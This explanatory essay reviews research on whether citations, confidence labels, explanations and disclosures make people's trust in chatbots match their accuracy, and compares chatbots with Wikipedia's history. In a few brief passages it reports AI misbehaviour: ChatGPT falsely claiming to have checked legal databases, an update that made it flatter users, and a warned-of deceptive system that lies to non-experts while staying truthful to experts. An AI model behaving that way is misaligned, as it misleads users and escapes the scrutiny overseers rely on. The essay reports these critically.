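Ding, Facciani and colleagues (2025), in *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers*, ran an experiment that separates the effect of a citation from the quality of the answer. In March 2024, 303 people each asked ChatGPT ten questions of their own through a custom website and rated their trust in each answer from 1 to 10. The researchers randomly assigned participants to see no citations, one or five. Some participants saw valid citations, which were the top Google results for the text of the answer, while others saw random links left over from earlier participants' questions.

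In the study by Ding and colleagues, the website added citations after ChatGPT had written the answer, so they could not make it more truthful. Participants trusted answers with citations more, even when the citations were random, though random citations raised trust less than valid ones. Five citations raised trust no more than one did. A valid citation may give readers some reason to believe an answer, but a random one doesn't, so the extra trust that random citations produced was unwarranted.

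Moving the mouse over a citation displayed its web address, so participants could easily have noticed when a random link didn't match the topic of the answer. They checked an address in only 193 of the 1,976 answers that had citations (9.8%), and 42% of the participants who saw citations did so at least once. These figures include participants who only glanced at the address, so the share who read a source was presumably lower.

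People gave lower ratings to the answers they checked. People who already doubt an answer have more reason to check it, as Ding and colleagues had predicted, so this does not prove that checking reduces trust. Answers with random citations that participants had checked averaged 7.55, compared with 7.73 for answers without citations, a difference that could be due to chance. Random citations seem to stop raising ratings once someone checks them, but there were few such cases.

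Surveys suggest that more people would click links than did so in the experiment, though still a minority. *Unreliable AI answers are 'good enough' for most users of platforms* (Reeves, 2026) describes a UK study that the polling company Ipsos conducted for a publishers' association. Of ChatGPT users, 26% said they would click at least one media link in a response. The figure was 34% for Google searches with an AI summary and 37% for Google's chatbot-like AI Mode. These are stated intentions, and publishers have an interest in the subject because they lose income when readers don't visit their sites.

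Readers who do not click a link may not learn where an answer came from. The Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy (2026) tested four models on 2,267 Canadian news events and found that the models linked to news sites but rarely named the newsroom in the text. Source quality may also matter little to users. *News Source Citing Patterns in AI Search Systems* (2025) found no significant association between users' preference for an answer and the quality of the news outlets it cited.

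People who don't open a chatbot's links may still doubt its answers. Nick Hagar, a researcher at Northwestern University, told a panel that people who get news from chatbots "know the answers they are getting are not perfect" but value the convenience, as Columbia Journalism Review (2026) reports. Someone who wants a rough idea of a story may reasonably accept some risk of error. But knowing that chatbots make mistakes doesn't enable that person to tell which answers contain them.

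### What a link contributes to each claim

Any effect of links on accuracy should be distinguished from the effect of the search behind them. Amani and colleagues took the prompts for which each model had chosen to search, reran them with search switched off, and had a language model grade the answers for factuality on a scale up to 5.

| Model | Factuality with search | Factuality without search |
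|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3 | 3.50 | 2.81 |
| Grok 4.3 | 3.81 | 3.30 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 3.13 | 2.50 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 3.29 | 3.41 |

Search helped three of the four models, although the grades showing this came within one point of human ratings only 67% to 77% of the time. But a company could run the same searches, hide the links and get the same improvement. The chatbots that cited most often in the 2026 news audit also didn't give the most accurate answers. Gemini 3 Pro had the lowest citation rate of the six and the third-highest accuracy, while GPT-5 had the second-highest citation rate and ranked fifth in accuracy. Links may still improve answers indirectly, by letting auditors embarrass a company into fixing its product. The fall in the BBC's figures from 51% to 37% is consistent with this, but newer models might have caused it without any audit.

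The evidence claim is much better supported. Seo and colleagues checked hundreds of thousands of citations from closed models using only the answers, the links and the open web. But they measured whether a page supports a statement, not whether the statement is true. Their check would pass a false statement that accurately repeats an inaccurate page and fail a true statement with a useless link. Links also don't show which pages the model used without citing, or why the search engine ranked a blog above a health agency.

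The trust claim holds only if links help people distinguish good answers from bad ones. Links can help readers who open the page and read it as carefully as the Uruguayan example requires. But most readers see only that a link is there, and when chatbots attach one to nearly every answer, its presence barely helps readers judge which answers are right.

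## What makes people trust a chatbot

Ding and colleagues' results with random links suggest that a company can raise users' trust in its chatbot without improving the answers or telling users anything useful about them. The claim that openness makes chatbots trusted is about calibrated trust, meaning trust that matches how reliable the chatbot is, but some well-known studies measure only how much people trust.

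### What people say they want

When researchers ask people what would make them trust a chatbot, the answers usually include openness. In *From keywords to semantics*, Halstead, Green and colleagues (2025) held online focus groups about using a language model to find datasets. The 27 participants all worked with research data and included doctoral students, academics, data service staff and local government analysts. They liked the idea of a faster search but worried about bias, unreliable results and gaps in the training data, which might leave the model without the "whole truth". Halstead and colleagues concluded that transparency could overcome these barriers.

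Many of the participants' requests were more about the results than the model. They wanted to know each dataset's strengths and weaknesses and how complete its documentation was. They also wanted a page of search results so they could choose for themselves. The discussion guide may have encouraged such replies, because it included a follow-up question about what information they would need to be sure the results were valid. Participants were also predicting how they would react to a more transparent tool, and people often predict their own reactions badly.

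Warren, Eser and colleagues (2026), in *When Should I Trust This?*, interviewed eight Americans aged 16 to 29 and showed them mock-ups of a chatbot that displayed its confidence in each answer. Four of the six researchers did the work at Meta, which makes a chatbot. All eight participants wanted to know how confident the chatbot was, and many also wanted sources. They expected an explanation of how the system reached its confidence score. One took a low score as a sign of honesty, as if the makers were telling users "we want to let you at least know we're trying".

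The participants disagreed about what the score meant. Some read a percentage as the chance that the answer was right, and others as the share of the answer that was right or came from the cited source. One thought high confidence meant that the system had already checked its answer. Several changed their interpretation during the interview. Someone who reads "85% confident" as a probability should expect about 15 wrong answers in every 100, but someone who reads it as "already checked" has no reason to check the answer. A company that published such a score without defining it would mislead some users, even though it was being open.

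### How much people trust chatbots now

People's reported trust in chatbots varies depending on whether they are asked about accuracy, usefulness or the companies. Pew Research Center's *Users of social media and AI chatbots for health information* (2026) draws on an October 2025 survey of 5,111 US adults. Of those who got health information from chatbots, 18% called it highly accurate and 23% called it not too accurate or not at all accurate. Among users of other sources, the share who rated the information highly accurate was 65% for healthcare providers, 48% for major health websites and 7% for social media.

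People who doubt a chatbot's accuracy may still find it useful. Pew Research Center surveyed 3,488 adults in June 2026 for *From Diagnoses to Treatments, Why Americans Use AI Chatbots for Health* (2026). Among those who used chatbots for health, 47% found the information extremely or very helpful, 48% somewhat helpful, and 5% unhelpful. This survey and the earlier one defined users differently, so their figures are not strictly comparable, but it is plausible that far more users find chatbots helpful than find them highly accurate. Convenience may explain part of the gap, since 48% of users in the earlier survey called chatbots highly convenient.

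International results for news are similar. The Reuters Institute's *Emerging uses of AI chatbots for news* (2026) reports that 20% of people trust news from chatbots, while 37% trust most news most of the time. The figures come from an online survey of almost 100,000 people in 48 markets, according to the University of Oxford's *Trust in news is at a ten-year low*. Among chatbot users, 44% trusted news from chatbots, compared with 17% of non-users. Only 10% of people use chatbots for news in a given week, so the 20% figure mainly reflects the views of people who don't.

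Pew found the same pattern for health. Among people who often get health information from chatbots, 45% called the information highly accurate, compared with 13% of less frequent users. Frequent users may trust chatbots more because they have received good answers, which would be a form of calibrated trust. But people who trusted chatbots from the start may also use them more, or frequent users may have stopped noticing errors. A survey taken at one point in time cannot distinguish between these explanations.

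People can trust a chatbot's answers without trusting the company that makes it. Someone who distrusts OpenAI may still believe ChatGPT's answer about a train timetable. *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) reports a February survey of 5,119 US adults. About six in ten were not confident that US companies would develop and use AI responsibly, yet 49% used chatbots, and about four in ten used them to search for information. Most non-users gave possible inaccuracy as a reason for not using chatbots, though more of them named lack of interest as a major reason. The University of Melbourne's *Global study reveals trust of AI remains a critical challenge* reports that more than half of over 48,000 people in 47 countries were unwilling to trust AI, but that question covered AI in general.

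None of these surveys compares people's trust with the error rate of the chatbot they use, so none can show whether people trust it too much or too little. Urman's survey about the summaries and extracts in Google's search results has the same limitation. Scientific American reports that about 70% of respondents considered these features objective. Urman thought frequent errors by search chatbots could damage people's view of search engines as impartial.

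Warren and colleagues also surveyed 1,000 US adults who used a chatbot at least once a month. On a scale from 1 to 5, the average rating was 3.39 for accuracy and 3.14 for trustworthiness. About 81% had noticed at least one false answer in the past 30 days, and nearly 95% said they checked answers at least some of the time. But in Ding and colleagues' experiment, participants looked at a link's address for fewer than one in ten of the answers that had links. Both findings could be right, because "some of the time" may mean rarely and people can check an answer without using its links. People may also overstate how often they check answers because checking makes them look careful.

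### Labels for confidence and sources

An experiment can put a number on calibrated trust by showing people both right and wrong answers:

calibration gap = average trust in right answers − average trust in wrong answers

A disclosure can widen this gap even if overall trust falls.

Warren and colleagues ran an experiment with 5,151 US adults who used generative AI at least monthly. Each person studied a screenshot of one chatbot conversation for at least 30 seconds. The question was about caring for a snake plant, the acceleration of a block or the dose of a blood pressure drug, and the chatbot's answer was either right or wrong. In one wrong answer, the chatbot advised watering the snake plant every day.

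The researchers randomly varied what appeared with the answer:

- nothing
- a small label giving high or low confidence
- the same label in a more prominent speech bubble
- a percentage, either 85% or 30%
- icons for sources
- icons for sources, plus a sentence such as "Plant experts agree"

Participants rated the answer's accuracy, whether they had enough information to judge it, and their trust in the chatbot, all from 1 to 5. They then learned whether the answer was right and rated their trust again.

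| What the researchers compared | Average ratings | Difference |
|---|---|---|
| Perceived accuracy of right and wrong answers | 3.78 and 3.63 | 0.15 |
| Perceived accuracy with high and low confidence shown | 3.77 and 3.62 | 0.15 |
| Enough information to judge: right and wrong answers | 3.44 and 3.37 | 0.07 |
| Enough information to judge: sources with a confidence sentence, and speech bubble | 3.50 and 3.34 | 0.16 |

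The first row is the most worrying. People rated wrong answers almost as accurate as right ones. Psychologists often express such a difference as Cohen's *d*, the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation, which measures how much individual ratings vary:

d = (3.776 − 3.628) / 0.92 ≈ 0.16

If the ratings followed a bell curve, a random person's rating of a right answer would be higher than another random person's rating of a wrong answer about 55% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

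The type of label made little difference. Small confidence labels and source icons produced slightly more trust than percentages (d = 0.13 and 0.16), and trust ratings often did not differ between people who saw a label and people who saw none. Yet most interview participants preferred percentages because they seemed more exact. A lower trust rating doesn't make percentages worse, since readers may understand a warning better from "30%" than from "low confidence".

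Participants were somewhat more influenced by whether the label expressed high or low confidence. The researchers had assigned this at random, so a wrong answer was as likely as a right one to carry a high-confidence label, and the labels could not, on average, help anyone tell right answers from wrong ones. Reliable labels might do better. The effects of correctness and confidence were each about 0.15 points, and Warren and colleagues found no significant interaction between them for perceived accuracy, so we can reasonably add them. If every right answer carried a high-confidence label and every wrong one a low-confidence label, the gap in perceived accuracy between right and wrong answers would be about 0.3 points, and if the labels were reversed, it would be close to zero.

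Even a perfect label would therefore have only a modest effect, at least in this setting. Participants saw one screenshot and had nothing to lose by misjudging it. They also could not open the sources to check the claim, which removed the main benefit of having sources. They still rated the combination of sources and a confidence sentence highest for giving people enough information.

### After people learn the truth

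Once participants learned whether the answer was right, the type of label no longer had a significant effect on trust, while the effect of correctness rose from d = 0.08 to a very large d = 1.94. Labels could still matter in ordinary use, because people often never find out whether an answer was right and act on their first impression.

Among people who saw some indication of confidence, trust rose by 0.45 points after a right answer and fell by 1.42 after a wrong one. Warren and colleagues connect people's harsh reaction to confident errors with research on algorithm aversion, the tendency to lose faith in an algorithm quickly after seeing it fail. But a larger fall than rise is not necessarily irrational. Suppose a user expects a share p of answers to be right. If that expectation is reasonable, the possible rises and falls in trust should balance out on average before the user learns the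 result:

p × rise = (1 − p) × fall, so fall / rise = p / (1 − p)

The observed ratio is 1.42 to 0.45, or about 3.1. A user who expected about 76% of answers to be right should revise their trust in roughly this proportion, because an error is more surprising than a success. The calculation treats trust ratings as probabilities, so it is only a rough guide. The size of the fall is harder to justify, because one answer is little evidence about a chatbot and 1.42 points is more than a third of the scale's range.

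Trust fell by an average of 0.57 points among people who had seen a high-confidence label and 0.41 among those who had seen a low-confidence one. Some of this difference may be because the first group started with more trust to lose. Still, interviewees also reacted strongly to the idea of a confident mistake, and one expected to stop using AI altogether. Warren and colleagues suggest that cautious confidence labels may be preferable. But if a chatbot labeled nearly every answer low-confidence, the labels would not help users find its mistakes.

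### A friendly style and a button for checking

Trust can also come from features that reveal nothing about a chatbot's design or data. In 2023 Urman told Scientific American that people might trust a conversational chatbot more than a detached search engine. The article also described a 2022 study of customer service chatbots in which people who perceived the conversation as more human-like trusted the company more. The study did not establish whether the style caused the trust, since people who already liked a company might also have found its chatbot more human.

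Liao and Sundar, in *Chat but Verify*, tested the effect of conversational style directly in a preregistered study of 477 people. McVerry (2026), in *Chatty chatbots can mislead users, but verification tools help, researchers find*, describes the procedure. Participants believed they were helping to test a new health assistant. Each chose a question from a prepared list, and the assistant replied with false information in a more or less conversational style. In one case it said that ginger can be more effective than chemotherapy against cancer. Participants then rated its credibility.

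People who got the more conversational replies were more likely to believe them. Liao and Sundar's explanation is that a conversational style suppresses the "negative machine heuristic", a mental shortcut by which people assume that machines are mechanical, can't make subjective judgments and can't detect emotions. McVerry doesn't give the size of the effect, but the result still counts against treating trust as a sign of quality, because people trusted the friendlier assistant more even though its answers were false.

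The same experiment compared four ways of prompting people to check:

| Version | What participants saw |
|---|---|
| No option | Only the reply |
| Warning | A small icon warning that the information might be wrong |
| Required check | A button they had to click before continuing |
| Optional check | A button they could click if they wanted |

The buttons let people check whether evidence supported the reply. Trust fell only among people who clicked them, and the warning icon alone did not lower it. Similarly, a June 2026 research review found that warnings may be a weak safeguard, according to TechRepublic's *AI Chatbot Warnings May Not Stop Hallucinations, Researchers Say* (2026). A general warning applies equally to every answer, so it doesn't help readers decide which ones to doubt.

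Nearly half of the participants who could choose whether to check the reply did so. In the experiment by Ding and colleagues, people inspected the links for a far smaller share of answers. Clicking a single button takes less effort than opening and reading a web page. But Liao and Sundar's participants thought they were testing a new product and saw only one answer, which may have made them unusually careful. People who choose to check may also already be more sceptical. The required check avoids this problem because everyone in that group had to click, but McVerry does not report the two groups separately.

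Every reply in the experiment was false, so less trust was always better. The result shows that checking can reduce trust in false replies, but not that it helps people match their trust to a reply's accuracy. A tool that made people doubt everything would have passed the same test. Showing true replies to half the participants would reveal whether their trust held steady or rose after a check.

### Explaining how a system works

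Advocates of openness usually want people to know how a system produces its results, which is more ambitious than providing a label or a button. Two influential experiments tested the effect of this knowledge before ChatGPT existed, using systems much simpler than a chatbot.

In 2016 René Kizilcec reported a field experiment with 103 students in an online course. The students marked one another's work, and an algorithm adjusted the marks to correct for harsh or lenient markers. Some students saw only their final grade, others also read an explanation of the adjustment, and a third group received both the explanation and detailed data on their marks. Kizilcec then asked how much the students trusted the grading.

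The explanation did not affect trust among students who got the grade they expected. Students who got a lower grade than expected trusted the system less, unless they had read the explanation. Adding the detailed data removed this benefit. Kizilcec concluded that designers should give neither too little information nor too much.

This result measures how much students trusted, not whether their trust was justified, though it is often used as a warning against excessive openness. The explanation reassured disappointed students whether or not their grades were fair. If the extra data led some of them to notice a real disagreement among their markers, their lower trust might have been justified. The sample was also small, with only about 34 students in each of the three groups, and fewer still who were disappointed with their grades.

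Forough Poursabzi-Sangdeh and four colleagues came closer to measuring calibration in a set of experiments, published in 2021, with 3,800 participants. People estimated the prices of New York apartments with help from a statistical model. The researchers varied whether participants could see how the model calculated its prediction and whether it used two features or eight. Participants who could see how the two-feature model worked were better at predicting its output. But they did not follow its predictions more closely, and they were worse at noticing and correcting its large mistakes.

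To see how such a mistake can arise, suppose a model values an apartment at $1,000 per square foot plus $350,000 per bathroom. A 700-square-foot apartment with one bathroom comes to $1.05 million. An unusual one of the same size with three bathrooms comes to $1.75 million, though few buyers would pay $700,000 more for two extra bathrooms in so little space. Someone looking at the apartment may sense that the price is wrong, but miss this if they are busy following the arithmetic, which is correct. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues thought information overload was the likely reason for their result.

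Kizilcec asked people how they felt about a decision that affected them and found that a moderate amount of explanation raised trust. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues observed what people did with a model's advice and found no increase in how closely they followed it when they could see its workings. An explanation may make a decision feel fairer without making anyone better at judging it. Neither experiment supports the idea that ordinary users will judge better how far to trust a system once they can see its workings. A chatbot also has billions of weights, while the apartment models had at most a handful.

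### Explanations and doubts in a chatbot's own words

Chatbots can explain their answers in ordinary language, which might avoid the overload. In a 2025 experiment with 308 people, Sunnie Kim and colleagues found that explanations made people rely more on a chatbot's answers, both right and wrong. When the chatbot provided sources, people relied less on its wrong answers. As Warren and colleagues recount, participants who checked the sources also became better at deciding when to rely on the chatbot's answers, though they still accepted some wrong ones.

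Ding and colleagues' results might suggest the opposite, but the studies differ in several ways. Ding and colleagues asked for trust ratings, and many of their links were random. Kim and colleagues gave people a task and measured whether they followed the chatbot. Readers can catch a wrong answer by checking a relevant source, and people with a task to complete probably have more reason to check than people who are only giving ratings.

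Admitting doubt can also help people judge when to trust a chatbot. In 2024 Kim and others gave 404 people medical questions, some with answers from a fictional search engine. When the system began an answer with words like "I'm not sure, but", people agreed with it less and got more questions right. Impersonal phrases such as "It's not clear, but" had a weaker effect. More accurate decisions are better evidence of well-calibrated trust than any trust rating. The finding also makes the overconfidence that Xia and colleagues studied in Olmo more serious, because expressions of doubt help only if the chatbot is more likely to be wrong when it uses them.

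Studies of highlighting give mixed results. In a 2025 study by Jessica Bo and others, cited by Warren and colleagues, highlighting the uncertain parts of an answer made people rely less on wrong answers but also reject more right ones. In another study that year, Hyo Jin Do and colleagues coloured phrases according to how factual they were. People found the answers easier to check and trusted them more, but this doesn't show that people made fewer mistakes.

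The first result can leave people worse off. In an invented example, a chatbot is right 80% of the time. Before highlighting, users accept 90% of its right answers and 60% of its wrong ones. Afterwards, they accept 75% of the right answers and 45% of the wrong ones.

| | Accept a right answer | Reject a wrong answer | Correct decisions in total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 0.80 × 0.90 = 72% | 0.20 × 0.40 = 8% | 80% |
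| After | 0.80 × 0.75 = 60% | 0.20 × 0.55 = 11% | 71% |

Users have become more sceptical and catch more errors, but they make fewer correct decisions because most of the answers they have started to reject are right. The gap between their acceptance rates for right and wrong answers is still 30 percentage points, so their trust has fallen without becoming better calibrated. The change could still be worthwhile if accepting a wrong answer did much more harm than rejecting a right one, as it might in medicine.

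### Disclosing training data and bias results

The experiments above gave users information about confidence, sources, reasons, or the workings of a small model, but not about a chatbot's training text or its score on a test of political bias. These last two are among the disclosures advocates of openness most often demand. The evidence on whether such disclosures lead to calibrated trust is therefore mostly indirect.

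*Label Over Logic?* (2026) tested a simpler disclosure, the origin of a piece of text. Participants read comments, some with faulty reasoning, that were labelled as written by a human, an AI or both, or had no label. Among the 415 who correctly identified their label, trust averaged 3.69 for human authorship, 2.88 for AI and 2.71 without a label. Readers without a label were slightly less confident about comments with faulty reasoning, while readers with a label showed no significant drop. The labels may have distracted people from the arguments, but the evidence is weak because the difference between the groups was not significant (p = 0.109).

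A description of training data could also make people trust a chatbot's false answers. If Meta had truthfully told Galactica's users that the model had learned mostly from scientific papers, they would probably have found its answers more believable, including the references it had invented. A single bias score for the whole chatbot has the same weakness, because it doesn't show which answers are slanted.

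Information about a particular answer seems more promising. A chatbot with searchable training data could warn users when the data contained very few documents on the subject of their question. Researchers could test this by showing people right and wrong answers with no disclosure, a general description of the data, or the specific warning, and comparing the calibration gaps. They could test political bias the same way, using slanted and balanced answers instead of wrong and right ones.

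Such an experiment would need about 4,700 people to have an 80% chance of detecting an effect if disclosure widens the calibration gap by 0.15 points, about the size of the effects that Warren and colleagues found. This assumes that the experiment compares one disclosure with none, each person rates one answer, and ratings vary as much as they did in that study. With only a few hundred people, researchers could easily miss a change of this size unless each person rated many answers.

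## How Wikipedia earned its reputation, and whether a chatbot could

Experiments on trust usually last a few minutes, but a reputation forms over years as many people find out how often a source is right. Wikipedia, an online encyclopaedia written by volunteers since 2001, is the best-known open source of information to have earned one. Anyone can edit most of its articles and read nearly all their earlier versions. Its history is therefore relevant to the claim that openness makes chatbots trusted, though openness was only one reason people's opinion of Wikipedia changed.

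### Early doubts about Wikipedia

At first, openness was a reason to distrust Wikipedia. In May 2005 an anonymous editor added a false claim to the biography of John Seigenthaler, a retired American newspaper editor, that people had suspected him of involvement in the assassinations of John and Robert Kennedy. The claim stayed online for about four months. *On trusting chatbots* (Magnus, 2025) quotes a question from a March 2006 New York Times article: "Can an article be judged as credible without knowing its author?"

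Wikipedia keeps a public history of each article, which at that time showed the internet address of any editor without an account. A critic of the site used the address to trace the Seigenthaler edit to a company in Nashville, and an employee admitted writing it as a joke. But the history had been public throughout those four months, during which one volunteer corrected a spelling mistake in the false biography and left the rest alone.

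Wikipedia then tightened its rules. In December 2005 the English edition stopped unregistered visitors from creating new articles, and administrators gained a way to close vandalised pages to new editors. Stricter rules for biographies of living people followed. Wikipedia also more firmly enforced its rule that readers must be able to check a statement against a reliable published source, so an editor's own knowledge does not count. Anyone can mark a sentence "citation needed" or delete a contentious claim that has no source.

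### The comparison with Britannica

In December 2005 the journal Nature published a comparison of Wikipedia with the Encyclopaedia Britannica. It sent experts pairs of science articles without telling them which encyclopaedia each came from, and received 42 usable reviews. The experts found four serious errors in each encyclopaedia. They also found 162 smaller errors, omissions or misleading statements in Wikipedia (about 3.9 per article) and 123 in Britannica (about 2.9).

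Britannica replied in March 2006 that the study was fatally flawed and asked Nature to retract it. It complained that Nature had sent some reviewers excerpts instead of whole articles, had taken some texts from other Britannica publications, and had not checked the reviewers' criticisms. Nature refused, saying the reviewers did not know which encyclopaedia each text came from, so their mistakes should have affected both equally.

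That answer addresses careless reviewers but not the excerpts, since a reviewer may count something as an omission because Nature cut it. Even by Nature's figures, Wikipedia had about a third more faults than Britannica. The test also covered only science, where pranks and grudges are probably less common than in biographies of living people. The test supports the modest conclusion that Wikipedia's science articles were not much worse than Britannica's, which surprised many people at the time.

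The reviewers reached this result by reading the finished articles and did not need Wikipedia's edit histories. The same method worked on an encyclopaedia whose editing was private. Openness mattered more afterwards, when Wikipedia's volunteers posted the list of errors on a public page and worked through it.

### What openness contributed

Britannica earned its reputation with paid editors and expert contributors, and outsiders never saw its drafts, so a source can become trusted without an open process. Wikipedia could not rely on its contributors' names. Its footnotes and edit histories partly made up for this by letting readers check a claim without knowing who wrote it.

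Few readers check Wikipedia's references. Tiziano Piccardi and colleagues found in a 2020 paper that only about one page view in 300 led to a click on a reference. Most people who trust Wikipedia therefore rely on other people's checking and on their own experience of finding it right.

Wikipedia also lets outsiders correct an error in an article, and the next reader sees the correction. With a fully open language model, outsiders can inspect the training data but cannot change what other users are told. Someone who finds an error in Olmo's data can report it to Ai2 or edit a private copy of the model.

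The edit button also caused trouble. Wikipedia's reputation improved while it was restricting who could edit what, so more openness did not simply produce more trust. Magnus thinks people partly just got over their worries, but also credits policies that made it harder to insert misinformation. We can't rerun the history without the edit button or without the policies, so we can't tell how much each contributed. The history does suggest that openness worked because volunteers used it to make corrections, under rules about what to correct.

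### Two limits of transparency

Magnus, a philosopher at the University at Albany, doubts that chatbots can earn a reputation the way Wikipedia did. He asks whether a user should believe a chatbot's answer without confirming it elsewhere, as he believes a shop's website when it lists a product as out of stock. He thinks transparency could help only to a limited extent, because companies keep many details secret and even a user who knew every detail could not form a sensible expectation of how likely an answer is to be true.

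Full openness would remove the first limit but not the second. Someone could read about every stage of Olmo's training and still not know whether to believe its answer about a medicine.

Magnus is almost as sceptical of reliability scores. Error rates differ between chatbots, subjects and question wordings, and companies keep changing their systems. If a chatbot stops giving a notorious wrong answer, its maker may have improved it overall or only patched that answer. He therefore turns to five methods that people already use to judge claims online, and argues that each fails or becomes much weaker with a chatbot.

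One method is to rely on authority. Magnus argues that a chatbot can't have any, because it models what people write and has no separate model of the world. He compares it to a program that learns chess from records of games mixed with conversation about chess. It might play well for a while, then make an illegal move or tell a story about Bobby Fischer. A known counterexample is a language model trained on moves in the board game Othello, which developed an internal representation of the board. Magnus replies that this model learned only from games, while a chatbot's training text may also include unrelated text such as Shakespeare's *Othello*.

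People also judge a source by its style. Someone who writes like a physicist has usually learned some physics. A chatbot can write like a physicist even when its physics is wrong, so fluency is no longer a useful sign of knowledge.

A reader can still reject an absurd answer, but it is less safe to accept an answer because it is plausible. A person who is guessing often sounds hesitant, but Magnus argues that a chatbot's tone need not reflect how well founded its answer is.

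The remaining methods are to test the source on a familiar subject and to compare several sources. Asking several chatbots, or one chatbot several times, adds little if the answers share the same faults. In 2023 a judge fined two lawyers for citing court cases that ChatGPT had invented. One had asked ChatGPT whether the cases were real, and it replied that it had checked legal databases, which it could not do. Comparing its answers with traditional sources would have worked, but Magnus asks why anyone who will consult those sources needs the chatbot.

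### The James-Rudner-Douglas thesis

Testing a source on familiar subjects seems the most sensible of the five methods, but Magnus gives a good example of how it can mislead. Only a handful of philosophy papers, including three of his own, use the label "James-Rudner-Douglas thesis". The thesis is related to the much-discussed argument from inductive risk, which holds that scientists must consider the harm an error would do when deciding whether the evidence is strong enough.

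Through 2023, when Magnus asked ChatGPT running on GPT-3.5 about the thesis directly, it usually replied that it had no information. If he asked about inductive risk first, it answered fairly well. But when he then asked how inductive risk was related to the thesis, it produced several paragraphs that were often badly wrong. One response attributed the thesis to William James, Karl Popper and C. I. Lewis, though the thesis's name is enough to show that two of these attributions are wrong.

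A user who knew about inductive risk but not the thesis would have tested ChatGPT on inductive risk, found it reliable, and believed what it then made up about the thesis. The test also led ChatGPT to give a false answer where it would otherwise have said it didn't know.

The test can be weak. Suppose, using invented figures, that a chatbot is right 95% of the time on widely discussed subjects and 40% of the time on obscure ones. If a user asks ten questions about a well-known subject and the errors are independent, the chance that all ten answers are right is 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%. The user may well see a perfect record and then move on to obscure subjects, where the chatbot is usually wrong.

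Magnus notes that it would be a coincidence if a human expert's knowledge ended exactly where the user's did. This is less of a coincidence with a chatbot, because Kalai and colleagues' theory predicts more errors on facts that are rare in the training text, which are also the facts a user is least likely to know.

### Chatbots that search and abstain

Magnus's examples come from a chatbot without web search. A current one could look up the thesis and link to the papers that use the name, and a chatbot connected to a legal database could check whether a case exists. This weakens his argument from authority. His own example of the shop also weakens it, because the shop's website has no concern for truth either. He believes the website because it normally draws on the stock records and is normally right, and a chatbot could deserve belief for the same reasons. Links don't guarantee that a chatbot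 is right, since Seo and colleagues found that chatbots misrepresented almost a third of the pages they cited.

Search also answers his question about why anyone would consult a chatbot as well as other sources. For *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026), NPR worked with NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news websites. They took 15 false stories that China, Iran, Russia or their allies had spread, and wrote two questions about each. One was neutral, and the other assumed the story was true, for example by asking why Ukraine had bombed a monastery that Russia had in fact shelled. In July 2026 they put the 30 questions to six chatbots with web access.

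On average, the chatbots debunked the stories about three-quarters of the time. They failed less often than search engines, even though the test counted a search engine as failing only if every relevant result on the first page repeated the falsehood. Mike Caulfield, an expert on digital literacy at the University of Washington, told NPR that he now prefers to start with AI tools when looking for sources outside his field. In one case, a chatbot found a correction that existed only in Turkish.

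The failures fit Magnus's worries better. Meta AI attributed a false story about Ukrainian soldiers to a French magazine that had never published it, and its answer raised no doubts until the sixth paragraph. Claude's answers were more likely to cite state-aligned media when they failed to debunk a story than when they succeeded. A chatbot that searches can consult several sources for the user, but it may choose bad ones.

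Abstaining partly answers the objection that chatbots make plausible guesses. Google's Gemini 4 models rarely give a wrong answer when they lack an expert fact, so a chatbot can learn to signal ignorance. But GPT-3.5 also disclaimed knowledge of the James-Rudner-Douglas thesis, and its response changed when another question came first, so users need to know whether a chatbot behaves consistently.

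For *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, the British fact-checking charity Full Fact asked leading models the same questions every day for ten weeks and marked the answers to 22 of the questions by hand. The models gave accurate answers to many questions, and none repeated the main misinformation connected with the more sensitive ones. But some presented outdated information as current, or described rules from one part of the UK as if they applied everywhere. In a handful of cases, the models were clearly inconsistent. One good answer is therefore limited evidence that the same chatbot will answer well the next day.

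Magnus is right that no single percentage can describe a chatbot. His objection is weaker against separate, dated scores for each version and subject. Such scores also avoid the second limit of transparency, because people can measure how often a chatbot's answers are true without having to work it out from the design.

### What a reputation needs

A source can earn a reputation for truth only if people can connect its past answers with its future ones. The source must have a stable identity and face some consequences when it is wrong, and others must be able to see its errors and measure its accuracy repeatedly. Wikipedia meets these conditions fairly well, while chatbots meet them unevenly.

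A chatbot's behaviour can change while its name stays the same. "ChatGPT" has referred to a long series of models, and the April 2025 update that made it flatter users kept the name they already knew. Wikipedia also changes constantly, but each version of an article has a date and remains available. Boyd (2024) points out in *Can We Trust AI Chatbots?* that people stop questioning an alarm clock because it does only what they set it to do. People ask a chatbot questions because they can't predict the answers, so they have to find consistency in its track record instead.

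A chatbot's errors are also harder to see. The falsehood about Seigenthaler was on one public page, where someone who knew him eventually found it. A chatbot might tell the same falsehood to a thousand people in private conversations. Evans and colleagues warn that a deceptive system could even tell the truth to experts and lie to those who know least, so the experts would have nothing to expose. Stanford HAI reports that about half of the US adults who get news from chatbots have seen information they thought was inaccurate, but about a third had trouble telling true claims from false ones.

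Testing has to continue because the systems change and because companies can correct the particular answers a test exposes. After NPR shared its failed queries with Microsoft, Bing no longer produced an AI summary for them, and Google also updated some of its responses. The changes may have protected users from those stories, but NPR would need new questions to find out whether the products had become more reliable.

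The weakest point is the penalty for falsehood. A person who lies may lose friends or a job, while a chatbot, as Evans and colleagues observe, need not care about its social standing. Blame has to fall on whoever built or deployed it, and they can often call the falsehood an accident. Another difficulty, which Boyd describes, is that people who think everyone is trying to mislead them may trust a chatbot because it seems to have no intentions. This trust does not depend on the chatbot's record, so errors may do little to reduce it.

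### Standards and judges

Evans and colleagues propose institutions that would supply the missing conditions. Their standard requires AI systems to avoid "negligent falsehoods", meaning statements that are unacceptably likely to be false and that an AI system of the time could feasibly have recognised as such. Nobody has to prove that the system intended to deceive or that anyone came to harm. The standard can rise as the technology improves.

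Two kinds of body would apply it. Certifiers would test a system before release, and adjudicators would judge particular statements after a challenge. A cheap automatic check could handle most complaints, leaving the difficult cases to expert panels. Certifiers would need the developer's cooperation to inspect the training process as well, but they could promise confidentiality.

A simple average can hide serious lies behind many small inaccuracies. Evans and colleagues suggest a way to give serious ones more weight, using an accuracy score from 0 for an obvious falsehood to 1 for a clear truth:

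severity = (1 − accuracy)ᵃ

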